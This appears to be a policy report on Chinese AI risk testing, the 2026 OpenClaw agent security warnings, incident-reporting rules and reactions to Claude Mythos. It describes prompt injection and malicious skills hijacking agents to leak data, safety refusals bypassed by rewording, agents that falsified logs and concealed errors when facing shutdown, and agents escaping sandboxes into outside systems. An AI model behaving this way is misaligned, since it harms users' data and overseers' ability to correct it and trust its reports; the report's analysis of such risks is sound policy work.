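In July the laboratory ran most open-weight models on its own computers. It used the developers' official APIs for the closed models, and an outside provider's API for the DeepSeek models and the largest Llama model (405 billion parameters). The February edition probably also relied on APIs for closed models. Through an API, the laboratory has the same access as any paying customer, so it cannot inspect the model, switch off the developer's safeguards or test anything before release.

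The laboratory could therefore test some of the leading closed American models, but not all of them. In July 2025 it had no results for OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, although both were on the market and stronger than the models it tested from those companies. In February 2026 it tested the newest flagship models of OpenAI and Google, but it tested Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet rather than the larger Opus. Paid access does not cover models that a developer withholds from the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos later in 2026.

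DeepSeek's absence from the February edition is surprising, given that its R1 model had solved more CyBench tasks than any other model in July.

In the July edition, the best Chinese models matched the best American ones on the CyBench competition tasks. On PACEBench, which is closer to a real attack, all five closed American models beat every Chinese model, and the best American score was three times the best Chinese one. The laboratory describes this as a gap between closed and open models. But every closed model tested was American and every Chinese model was open-weight, so it is unclear whether the gap reflects openness or country of origin. Among open-weight models, the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B beat Mistral's model on PACEBench, and all four Llama models scored zero.

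### Concordia AI's risk monitoring platform

Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, Concordia's summary of the first report, the platform covers models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It monitors cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks.

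The platform gives each model a Capability Score and a Safety Score. The Safety Score covers such things as whether the model refuses harmful requests. A separate Risk Index for each of the four areas rates how dangerous the model is, given both its capability and its safety. A very capable model with strong safeguards can therefore have a low Risk Index.

The first report covered the third quarter of 2025 and compared the highest Risk Index reached so far with that of a year earlier. The index had risen by 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biological risks, 17 percent for chemical risks and 50 percent for loss of control. The GPT and Claude families stayed at low risk in all four areas. In the three areas of misuse, the risk from DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models spiked early and then declined. Loss-of-control risk rose sharply for xAI's Grok, and biological risk rose steeply for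 Tencent's Hunyuan.

The models' main weakness was their safeguards. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15 percent of the models refused more than 80 percent of the time, and 35 percent refused less than 20 percent of the time. Only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 out of 100 for resisting attempts to get around their safeguards. Only four models scored above 80 on a test of honesty, which Concordia AI treats as an early indicator of loss-of-control risk.

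In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* announced first-quarter results showing that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. A plausible explanation is that developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests more reliably than they can make it honest. In China, regulation may add to the difference, since the filing standard tests for refusals but not for deception.

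In the next update, in August 2026, Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold, compared with increases of 17 to 50 percent in the first report, and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Part of the jump may come from version 2.0 of the platform, which Concordia AI launched at the World AI Conference on 19 July, because new tests or a new scale could raise the indices even if the models had not changed. But the models had also improved a great deal, so it would be a mistake to attribute the whole rise to the new version.

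### Where the two agree and differ

Both found that models were getting better at cyberattacks, that reasoning models had become more capable but not safer, and that some models were better than human experts at finding mistakes in biology procedures.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the laboratory and Concordia AI wrote the underlying framework together and both use CyBench and the same test of biology procedures. If either test overestimates what models can do, both sets of results will too.

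The laboratory and Concordia AI disagree mainly over which models are riskier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most dangerous model on the laboratory's PACEBench test, but the Claude family was among the safest on Concordia AI's platform. The laboratory bases its cyber score only on how many tasks a model completes, and it presents the tasks as legitimate security work, so strong safeguards make little difference. Concordia AI gives a model credit for refusing.

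Concordia AI's approach suits closed models, whose developers can keep the safeguards in place, while the laboratory's suits open-weight models, because only a model's ability matters once a user has removed its safeguards. DeepSeek-R1's CyBench result is therefore arguably more serious than the same score from a closed model, even though the laboratory put both in the green zone.

Concordia AI's first report also shows how quickly models can reach the laboratory's warning lines. The top CyBench score on Concordia's platform rose from 25 to 40 percent in a year, and the laboratory's yellow line is 40 percent. Concordia and the laboratory may not have run the test in the same way, but a model scoring 40 percent by late 2025 means that the laboratory's green result from July was soon out of date.

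Concordia AI and the laboratory also differ in independence. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes Concordia AI as a "mission-driven, independent social enterprise". Five of the framework's eight contributors work for Concordia AI and the other three for Z.AI, the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu. Concordia AI therefore works closely with a company whose models belong on any list like Concordia AI's, while the laboratory's ties are to the state.

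### What regulators have done with the results

There is no public sign that a Chinese regulator has acted on either set of results. The CAC does not ask companies for a model's zone or Risk Index when they file a service, and no ministry has announced restricting a model because of either.

AI Safety in China reported that two state media outlets, the *People's Daily* and a Xinhua newspaper, had covered Concordia AI's platform, so officials could easily have learned of it. In November 2025, experts at the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, proposed shared tools for testing models and a cross-border early-warning system. But the official accounts of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI.

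The laboratory's influence is more likely to come through people. Zhou Bowen can bring its methods to TC260 directly, and other institutes could use the testing software its researchers have published. According to Concordia AI, the CAC warned in September 2026 about loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology. The laboratory and Concordia AI had both been testing for these dangers, but this does not prove that their work led to the warning.

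Even a red result might not lead to action, because it is unclear who could order a company to stop. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued in late 2025 that the State Council needs explicit legal authority to suspend the development or use of AI systems that pose extreme risks, with strict conditions to prevent abuse of that power. The laboratory's red lines could serve as some of those conditions, but for cyberattacks it would first have to build a test that can detect whether a model has crossed the line.

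The export controls proposed in October 2026 may give the laboratory's work a more immediate use. The draft ban covers models that can copy themselves, an ability the laboratory has been testing for since July 2025.

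## The OpenClaw warnings of 2026

Between 5 February and 31 March 2026, China's industry ministry, national emergency response team, intelligence service and main standards committee issued warnings or guidance about the AI agent OpenClaw. Unlike CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests, which look for possible risks in models, these notices concerned software that many people had already installed on their own computers.

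### What OpenClaw is and why it spread

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that appeared in November 2025 and was previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot. A user gives it instructions through a chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. It can then research a topic on several websites, draft emails or arrange a calendar, according to *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study by IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology.

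The agent needs broad access to do this. Xiamen University Tan Kah Kee College's *Full-Chain Analysis of OpenClaw's Security Risks* (2026) lists access to the user's files, passwords, API keys, browser history and cookies. OpenClaw can also run system commands and install add-ons, called skills, written by strangers. Anyone who takes control of the agent can therefore reach almost everything its owner can.

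OpenClaw's icon is a lobster, so Chinese users call setting it up "raising lobsters". Xinmin Weekly (2026), a Shanghai magazine, reports that the entrepreneur Fu Sheng demonstrated his agent to a live audience of 550,000. The agent updated a website in two minutes and opened WeChat to tell his contacts about it. It had also traced an earlier failure to a bug in OpenClaw's code and reported the bug to the project.

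The big Chinese cloud platforms offered one-click installation of OpenClaw on their servers, so the agent could keep working while its owner's computer was off. A Guiyang newspaper reported on 11 March that about a thousand people had queued outside Tencent's building in Shenzhen to "adopt" an agent. Technicians were charging 500 yuan to install the program at home, and some customers had already paid 199 yuan to have it removed.

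Government policy also helped OpenClaw spread. The five-year plan released in early March promotes AI in every major sector under the label "AI+", according to Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026). The cities of Hefei and Shenzhen went further, issuing policies to support "raising lobsters", according to Qi's article *Preventing Safety Hazards in Utilizing Open-source AI Agent* (2026) in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. Local governments were promoting the software while national agencies warned about it.

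### The official response, step by step

Security researchers outside the Chinese government found the first problems. In late January, a team at the company DepthFirst discovered a flaw in OpenClaw, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026). Between 27 January and 1 February, researchers found more than 230 malicious OpenClaw skills. Some posed as tools for trading cryptocurrency but led users to install software that stole passwords, according to *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) by ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team.

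On 5 February, MIIT's National Vulnerability Database (NVDB), which tracks software flaws, issued an early warning of "relatively high security risks" in certain versions of OpenClaw. The ministry had found people running the agent with weak security settings and urged stricter precautions, according to VOI's *China Warns of OpenClaw Security Threat*, an Indonesian report that cites Reuters.

In practice, such warnings are lists of technical tasks. For example, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Checking Security Risks in OpenClaw and Other Open-Source Agents* tells users to make sure the agent does not accept connections from the campus network or the internet. It also tells them to turn on authentication, which is off by default, to run OpenClaw from an account with few privileges, and to replace any API keys they have given it, because the program stores them in plain text.

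According to the Xiamen college, researchers had disclosed at least 110 flaws in OpenClaw by the end of February, three of them with public attack code. The college also cites the security company SecurityScorecard, which counted more than 135,000 installations worldwide that anyone could find on the public internet.

CNCERT then issued its own alert, calling OpenClaw's default settings "extremely fragile", according to China Daily. It warned about known flaws, malicious skills and prompt injection through web pages that the agent reads, and said the agent could misunderstand its owner. Such a mistake could make OpenClaw delete or send out emails, passwords and core business data, according to Shanghai Jian Qiao University's *Notice on the Safe Use of OpenClaw Agent Software*, whose description of the program closely matches CNCERT's.

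About a week later, in mid-March, the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which addressed ordinary users in their own slang. It warned that OpenClaw could become a channel for misinformation, which fits the ministry's wider concern about political rumours. AI Safety in China reports that the manual's title drew more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, and that WeChat users forwarded a *People's Daily* article on the CNCERT alert more than 100,000 times.

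On 22 March, CNCERT and the Cyber Security Association of China issued separate recommendations for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers. Many installations were still directly reachable from the internet (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*). The guidance advised ordinary users to run OpenClaw on a separate device or in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps the agent away from their files (*China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, cloud providers, developers*, 2026).

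On 31 March, TC260 published a draft practice guide for "OpenClaw-type" agents and took comments until 15 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation* (2026). The draft tells users how to install, configure, run and uninstall such an agent, and how to choose a cloud service for it. Because it covers a class of software, it could remain relevant after OpenClaw's popularity fades.

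**The AIIA's tests.** The AI Industry Alliance focused on the cloud companies, collecting good practices and running security tests. This made sense because a provider can change the default settings for all its customers at once, whereas CNCERT had to persuade customers one by one. Thirteen Chinese companies had already signed the alliance's commitments on agent safety in early February. AI Safety in China's account doesn't include test results or name the providers. If the alliance leaves out names, as CAICT usually does, customers may never learn which service did worst.

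Chinese companies also added flaws of their own. The cybersecurity company Qihoo 360 accidentally included a private encryption key in the installation package for its OpenClaw-based assistant, according to the OECD's *Chinese AI Security Firm Leaks SSL Private Key in OpenClaw-Based Product* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents. An attacker with that key could have intercepted users' communications.

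### The emergency guide and the reporting rules

Two documents govern what happens after an AI incident, TC260's emergency-response guide for generative AI services and the CAC's binding rules on reporting any serious cybersecurity incident. Both date from September 2025, before OpenClaw existed.

The guide's main types of incident are content, data and cyberattacks, though MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) counts ten categories in all. The guide grades an incident by how important the affected service or data is, how much business the provider loses and how much harm society suffers. The four levels are "especially major" (level 1), "major" (level 2), "significant" and "general". A mass leak of sensitive personal data, for example, is level 2. Under the guide, providers should train a response team in advance and review each incident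 afterwards. If suspending the service is not enough, they can retrain the model.

The CAC's rules took effect on 1 November 2025 and apply to anyone who runs a network or provides services through one in China. They also use four tiers, but with numerical thresholds, and an incident belongs to a tier if it reaches any one of that tier's thresholds. The table shows three of the thresholds listed in *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures*, a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

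| Tier | People whose data leaks | Direct economic loss | Complete outage of critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particularly major | Over 100 million | Over 100 million yuan | Over 6 hours |
| Major | Over 10 million | Over 20 million yuan | Over 1 hour |
| Relatively major | Over 1 million | Over 5 million yuan | Over 10 minutes |
| General | Fewer | Less | Shorter |

The deadline depends on who suffers the incident.

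| Who suffers the incident | Reports to | Deadline | Next step for the two highest tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids | The department that protects their sector, and the police | 1 hour | The department tells the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security within 30 minutes |
| Central government bodies and their subordinate units | The cyberspace office of their own department | 2 hours | That office tells the CAC within 1 hour |
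| Everyone else | The provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours | The provincial office tells the CAC within 1 hour |

Lawyers disagree about whether operators must report "general" incidents. Latham & Watkins thinks operators must report incidents of every tier. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) says the duty starts at the "relatively major" tier. Morgan Lewis' reading seems better, since the full translation in China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* limits the duty to the top three tiers. The official reporting website also offers only those three, according to AnJie Broad's *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2025).

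### One agent incident, from the shop to the regulator

Suppose an online clothing shop in Zhejiang runs an OpenClaw agent on a rented cloud server to answer customers and look up their orders. An attacker sends a message with hidden instructions, and the agent copies out the names, addresses and phone numbers of 1.2 million customers. An engineer notices at nine in the morning.

The leak affects more than one million people but not more than ten million, so it is "relatively major". The shop must tell Zhejiang's cyberspace office by 1 p.m., for example through the national 12387 hotline. It must describe the systems involved, the harm and what it has done so far, but can explain the cause later. It must also tell the police, because someone has probably committed a crime. The cloud company's duty is to tell the shop, whose contract should require its service providers to report any incident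 they notice.

The CAC in Beijing may not be told that day. Latham & Watkins reads the one-hour deadline for provincial offices as covering only the two highest tiers, although China Law Library's translation contains no such limit. If the agent had leaked the data of 12 million customers, the provincial office would clearly have had to tell Beijing within an hour. If it had shut down a regional power grid for 15 minutes, the grid company would have had one hour to tell its sector's protection department and the police.

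Within 30 days of resolving the incident, the shop must also submit a full account of causes, losses and responsibility. Officials would probably learn from this account how the agent misbehaved. The form that AnJie Broad translates has no field for the AI system involved, so the authorities would have to read each report to count agent incidents.

The emergency guide fits this case less well, because it addresses companies that provide generative AI services and the shop only uses such a service. The provider of the underlying model might notice the hidden instructions if it monitors inputs as the guide recommends. It might also grade the same leak as level 2, since the guide's example of that level is a mass leak of sensitive personal data. A telecoms company would also have to consider MIIT's four-level emergency plan for data incidents in the industries the ministry oversees.

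The March warnings were not binding, but they could affect penalties. The CAC's rules allow lighter penalties for an operator that took reasonable precautions and reported on time. A shop that left OpenClaw on its default settings after CNCERT's alert would struggle to claim it had taken such precautions. AnJie Broad notes that the law on personal information allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of a year's revenue.

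### From warnings to rules on agents

In the spring, TC260 published a 90-page report on agents, which AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) summarises. The committee examined how agents perceive, plan, remember and act, and identified 11 threats. Most are practical, such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. But it also recommended limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, so it had at least considered agents that stop following instructions.

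TC260 proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. The list begins with a general security framework and includes standards for testing agents and for several agents working together. Chinese drafters had already started on a national standard for agent security frameworks before the OpenClaw episode, which AI Safety in China expects to speed up the work considerably.

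In May 2026, the CAC and other agencies issued joint guidelines on agents. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" next to data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities, The Straits Times reports. They also say that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

The surrounding words suggest that the phrase has a fairly modest meaning. It would probably cover an agent that deletes its owner's files after misreading an instruction, which is far milder than the scenario in TC260's Framework. These milder failures are still useful to regulators because they happen often enough to learn from.

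Drafters are still working on the mandatory national standard on agent safety, the strictest instrument. It is unclear whether this is a stronger version of the framework standard at the top of TC260's list. Until it takes effect, the OpenClaw episode has led to a lot of advice but no binding technical test for agents.

### How fast was the reaction?

The first reaction was quick for a software problem. The NVDB issued its warning within about two weeks of DepthFirst's discovery, and one day after the University of Toronto and ThaiCERT notices. Singapore's cybersecurity agency published its general *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) on 28 May, almost four months later, though it may have warned about individual flaws earlier.

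CNCERT did not warn the public until 33 days after the NVDB's alert, and the queues had formed by then. The agencies then moved fast, publishing advice for four groups 12 days later and a draft guide nine days after that. It seems that the technical side of the system worked in days, but that officials spoke to the public only because OpenClaw had become a craze.

It is hard to say whether the warnings made anyone safer. The Shanghai university's notice gives a figure of more than 340,000 exposed installations, far above the Xiamen college's figure for February. But both counts are worldwide and may use different methods, so they reveal little about Chinese users. People certainly read the warnings, and some paid to have OpenClaw removed, though they may have done so because it was expensive to run.

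The case was also unusually easy to monitor because OpenClaw's code is public, researchers abroad published its flaws, and anyone can scan the internet for exposed installations. Chinese agencies therefore did not need a developer's private test results. With a closed frontier model, the developer may be the only one who knows about a dangerous ability.

### Would the system catch a risk that is not a software flaw?

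Some of the problems with OpenClaw did not come from software flaws. The OECD's *AI Agent 'OpenClaw' Causes Academic Fraud and Financial Loss* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, describes papers with invented references and users who faced unexpected bills because the agent kept running. Neither problem fits obviously in a vulnerability database. The reporting rules would miss them too, because the rules count losses per incident. If 10,000 users each lost 1,000 yuan, the total would be twice the threshold for a "relatively major" incident, but no single operator would have anything to report.

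The rules cover large accidents better. The CAC defines an incident as harm to networks, systems or data that also hurts the state, society or the economy, and its list of possible causes is open-ended. A hospital whose agent misread an instruction and wiped patient records would have to report the loss if it were serious enough, even though nobody had attacked the hospital and the software had worked as designed. CNCERT's alert also covers misunderstood instructions, which is further evidence that officials look beyond flaws and attackers.

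Reporting is weakest for dangerous behaviour that does no damage. If an agent ignores an order to stop but its operator shuts it down before it harms a network, the operator has nothing to report. A government worried about loss of control would most want to know about this kind of event. Singapore, Britain and the United States have similar gaps, but Chinese officials have given loss of control unusual prominence in their documents.

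An agent might also hide what it did. Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile gave ten leading models tasks that they could finish only by doing something malicious. AI Safety in China reports that eight of them misbehaved more than 65 percent of the time, and that agents that seemed to face a shutdown falsified logs and concealed errors. The dilemmas were staged, so the rates are weak evidence of how agents behave in everyday use. But an operator who has to explain an incident within 30 days will often rely on the agent's logs.

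Regulators could close part of this gap without a new reporting system. The May guidelines already call for developers to discover and block improper behaviour, so developers that comply should have records of near misses. The mandatory standard could require them to report the serious ones to the CAC.

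## Claude Mythos: following an American model from outside

Chinese agencies could follow OpenClaw closely because anyone can read its code, but access to Claude Mythos Preview, which the American developer Anthropic announced in April 2026, is restricted. Anthropic considered the model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it gave access only to chosen partners, and none of those it named is a Chinese company. Five months later, China's Minister of State Security cited Mythos as a sign of serious danger to the country's infrastructure, although no Chinese body is publicly known to have tested it.

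### How Chinese users lost access

American developers began closing their services to China well before Mythos. OpenAI never officially offered its models in mainland China, but many Chinese developers used them through its API until July 2024, when the company started blocking traffic from countries it does not serve. In September 2025 Anthropic began restricting access by ownership as well as location. Its terms now exclude any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from an unserved region such as China, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore is excluded too.

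People can get around these rules. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) says that, shortly before the minister's article, Anthropic reported on a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to largely automate its search for software flaws. Anthropic identified two of its members as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. The group found several zero-day flaws, meaning flaws the maker does not yet know about, in a major security product.

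Alibaba is another example. It banned internal use of Claude after a Chinese vulnerability database reported a backdoor in it, according to Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. The ban makes little sense unless some of Alibaba's staff were using Claude, although Anthropic's terms exclude companies like Alibaba.

Mythos Preview is much harder to access, because Anthropic chooses who can use it. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, a consortium that uses the model to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers discover them. Its members include Microsoft, Apple, Google, Cisco, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations, according to The News' *Project Glasswing explained*.

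In June the American government also intervened, ordering Anthropic to keep foreign citizens from using Mythos 5, a newer version, and Fable 5, a simplified version that Anthropic had released to the public. Zhao's *Mythos Finds Flaws in US Intelligence Systems within Hours*, published by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reported that Anthropic disagreed with the government's assessment but complied by switching off both models for every customer.

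Chinese regulators have little leverage over any of this. Their filing rule lets them question a foreign company that launches a service in mainland China, but Anthropic does not offer one there.

### What a Chinese analyst can still read

Much about Mythos is public, although Anthropic did not release the model publicly. The company published a system card, which is a developer's report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. On a test of reproducing known software flaws, Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent, against 66.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model. It also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic reported these results itself and gains commercially from an impressive model, but outsiders can check a particular flaw once the software's maintainers have published a fix.

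The UK AI Security Institute independently tested Mythos Preview by running it ten times through a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The model completed the attack three times, and no earlier model had completed it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, tested a few weeks later, succeeded in two of ten runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). A difference of one run in ten is too small to rank the two models. An analyst in Beijing could reasonably conclude that the ability was already spreading beyond one company.

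Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing*, which the American internet company also published in Chinese, may be the most useful document for a Chinese engineer. Cloudflare ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. Other leading models found many of the same flaws but usually stopped after describing them. Mythos could combine several minor flaws into one attack, then write and run code to prove it worked.

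Cloudflare also found that the model sometimes refused legitimate security work but could comply when the request was reworded. It concluded that such refusals are too inconsistent to serve as a complete safeguard.

According to the same report, Cloudflare got good results by giving many agents narrow tasks in parallel, such as looking for one type of flaw in one function, and having a second agent, running on a different model, try to refute each finding. A Chinese security company could copy this method with a domestic model. Cisco, another partner, has published a Chinese-language guide to defending against AI-driven attacks, drawing on its work with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's version of GPT-5.5 for security specialists.

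Press reports add claims that are harder to check. Zhao relayed an Associated Press story in which an anonymous American official said that Mythos had found flaws in highly classified government systems within hours, but that this did not mean it had broken into them in that time. Senator Mark Warner had given a more dramatic account at a hearing on 11 June, quoting the head of the National Security Agency as saying that the tool had got into almost all of the classified systems. Chinese readers have no way to tell which account is more accurate.

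The last source is third-party testing. Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested several closed American models through their developers' APIs, and a researcher could try the same with a public relative of Mythos. This would give only a rough idea of Mythos, since Anthropic simplifies the public version and adds safeguards to it.

An analyst at CNCERT still could not tell whether Mythos could break into a Chinese power company. The British institute tested the model on a simulated corporate network, and Cloudflare tested it on its own code. Geopolitechs notes that Anthropic withheld many details because most of the flaws were still unpatched or within a disclosure period, so the analyst would not know how many of the flaws affect software used in China. The best substitute would probably be to run a strong Chinese model on Chinese industrial software, using a method like Cloudflare's, and treat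 the result as the minimum that Mythos could do.

### From April to August: doubters and salesmen

In May, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told ChinaTalk that he had heard conflicting accounts of officials' reactions from people who deal with different parts of the Chinese bureaucracy. Some officials played Mythos down as a kind of cyber problem they had handled for years, while others seemed shaken and wanted to talk about it. This evidence is second-hand, but it is the best available on the first weeks.

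Some of the scepticism was about American motives rather than the model. In the unofficial talks that Geopolitechs describes, Chinese participants argued that a country truly worried about frontier AI would first regulate its own companies. Some observers also thought the United States tends to seek negotiated limits when its technological lead is small and to rely on pressure when its lead is large.

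There were also technical reasons for doubt. Ning Zhang, a security researcher at Washington University in St. Louis, told WashU (2026), his university's news service, that existing defences may still stop an attacker who has found a flaw. Defenders can also examine their own code directly, while attackers usually have to work from outside. More than a hundred American security experts and industry figures asked Washington to withdraw its June order, writing that Mythos was very good at finding flaws and turning them into weapons but had no irreplaceable advantage. Many of them already used other models, including open-source ones, for security checks.

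The Chinese security industry was much less doubtful. On 4 June The Paper, a Shanghai news site, reported practitioners' view that Mythos had ended the old routine of finding a flaw and then patching it. They reasoned that a patch helps only if defenders install it before someone attacks, and a model that writes working attacks within hours leaves less time to do so. They also expected demand for their products to grow.

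Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, called for a Chinese "Mythos" in a speech at his company's conference in Beijing on 24 June, according to Sina's *Full Text of Zhou Hongyi's Speech at ISC.AI 2026* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that he compared the American model to an atomic weapon. In the same speech he launched two products, an agent that searches for flaws and an automated defence system.

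Zhou's comparison is weak evidence about Mythos because 360 had no known access to the model and his warning was also an advertisement. His speech is still informative about the Chinese market, because 360 announced partnerships with domestic makers of chips and operating systems. Those products are common in government offices, and American companies have little reason to check them for flaws.

ChinaTechNews links the conference to a new training alliance between Xidian University, eight other universities and companies including Huawei and Alibaba. The alliance has its own range for practising attacks and defences. ChinaTechNews uses rather heated language to present the conference and the alliance as one mobilisation against Mythos, but the universities may well have planned the alliance before the model appeared.

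Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, was instead more worried about governments misreading each other than about any one model. She argued that if an AI system malfunctioned and damaged another country's network, that country might have little time to tell a technical failure from a deliberate attack, and could retaliate for an accident.

She also described an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, since the people who understand frontier models mostly work in companies and universities, while governments have the power to act in a crisis. In China the gap is wider for a model like Mythos, because the companies that understand it best are foreign.

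### The press conference of 1 September

The CAC gave its own assessment at a press conference for the annual cybersecurity week. Wang Lihong, deputy head of its Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, named five security risks. TMTPost's *CAC Says AI Faces Five Main Kinds of Security Risk* (2026) gives her headings, and Global Times reports the explanations:

- AI has built-in weaknesses that are hard to remove, such as opaque algorithms and biased training data, so it is difficult to rely on where errors are dangerous.
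- Models' abilities have jumped, which overturns traditional approaches to security and brings extreme risks of loss of control.
- Agents such as OpenClaw are evolving quickly, and new kinds of risk appear with them.
- People can misuse AI to produce illegal content or to enter ethically sensitive fields of biology and genetics more easily. Wang also put the loss of jobs under this heading.
- Some countries pursue "technological hegemony" through export controls and, she said, misleading tests of other countries' models.

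The second risk Wang described concerns models like Mythos, though she does not name Mythos in the published accounts. She said that frontier models' ability to find flaws had overturned the traditional logic of cyber defence. Security practitioners had made nearly the same argument in The Paper three months earlier, so the idea may have reached the CAC from the industry. It is also fairly obvious, and officials could have thought of it themselves.

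Her evidence for loss of control was more specific. She pointed to recent incidents at "several tech giants" in which models escaped sandboxes during safety tests and entered outside systems without permission. In the best-known case, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, which both companies disclosed themselves. Wang cited no Chinese tests or incidents.

The press conference still marks a change in official language. Less than a year after CAICT gave loss of control a medium-low priority, a senior CAC official described extreme forms of the risk as already emerging. The main developments in between were disclosures by foreign companies.

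### The minister names two models

On 13 September, *China Cyberspace*, the CAC's magazine, published an article by Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that the article names Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber in both Chinese and English. Chen wrote that the two models mark a point at which AI greatly speeds up the discovery of flaws and the development of malicious software and makes both easier to use as weapons. In his view, this seriously threatens China's critical information infrastructure.

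Chen listed six risks: political security, cyberattacks, espionage and data leaks, foreign control of technology, problems with governing society by algorithm, and military use. On military use, he pointed to AI in the American and Israeli war with Iran, according to Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them 'fearmongering'*.

In the passage on cyberattacks, Chen predicted a phase of "vulnerability industrialization, fully automated attack and defense, and AI versus AI". He added that some countries and organisations can now find flaws quickly and in bulk, link them into a path of attack and carry out complex break-ins automatically. This closely matches what was already public. Cloudflare had described how Mythos links flaws together, and the British institute had shown that the model could complete a long attack, so Chen could have written the passage without secret information.

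He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China, as Martin points out, and he gave no example of an attack. Martin also says that newly reported flaws have reached record levels since June, but that cyberattacks have not risen in proportion. That fits Zhang's point that finding a flaw is only part of an attack, though it may also mean that attackers need more time.

OpenAI announced GPT-5.5-Cyber in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) as a limited preview for defenders. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) describes it as a more permissive version of GPT-5.5 for users whom OpenAI has vetted. It therefore differs from the ordinary model largely in who may use it and for what. The developers of both models in Chen's article choose who can use them, and Chinese defenders are unlikely to get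 access.

China Daily, a state-run English-language newspaper, mentions the danger to infrastructure in its account of the article but leaves out both model names, the detail that made headlines elsewhere.

### What the Chinese claims rest on

| Speaker | Claim | Evidence given | Chinese testing of Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security practitioners in The Paper, 4 June | Finding and patching flaws no longer works | Anthropic's announcement of Mythos | None reported |
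| Zhou Hongyi of 360, 24 June | Mythos is like an atomic weapon, and China needs its own | Mythos's reported abilities | None reported, though 360 showed its own tools |
| Wang Lihong of the CAC, 1 September | New abilities overturn traditional security, and extreme loss of control is emerging | Incidents at foreign companies | None reported |
| Xiao of Tsinghua, 3 September | Accidents could cause a crisis between governments | Public incidents, and a Chinese report of a backdoor in Claude | None, since the backdoor report concerns Claude in general |
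| Chen Yixin of the MSS, 13 September | Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber raise the danger to infrastructure | The models' abilities, with no attack cited | None reported |

The backdoor report is the nearest thing to a Chinese test of an Anthropic product. It concerns whether Claude is safe to install, because a vulnerability database deals with faults that could harm a product's users. The Chinese system for tracking software flaws can be used to check this for any foreign program that people in China manage to run. No public Chinese body has answered the separate question of whether Mythos can break into other systems.

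The Ministry of State Security may know more than its minister published. It could have obtained partners' reports or learned about the tests on American classified systems. The minister could have written the article without such information, but an intelligence service would be unlikely to reveal that it had any.

### Attempts at a direct channel

The simplest way for China to learn about an American model would be to hear about it from Americans. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. American officials mostly raised misuse of AI, including by China, while Chinese officials mostly criticised American restrictions on China's industry. Geopolitechs reports that some Americans complained privately that the Chinese delegation consisted largely of diplomats and general policy officials, and that the talks hardly touched frontier risks. A few months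 later, the United States hosted a meeting of a network of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China.

The Trump administration at first showed little interest in reviving the talks. Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official on China, told ChinaTalk that its change of mind seemed directly tied to Mythos, which made dangerous abilities look like a present problem. On 24 April an American Treasury official said that AI would be on the agenda when Trump visited Beijing. China's foreign ministry was asked on 7 May about reports of a new dialogue and said only that it had no information. It seemed to Sheehan that the Americans were pushing the subject.

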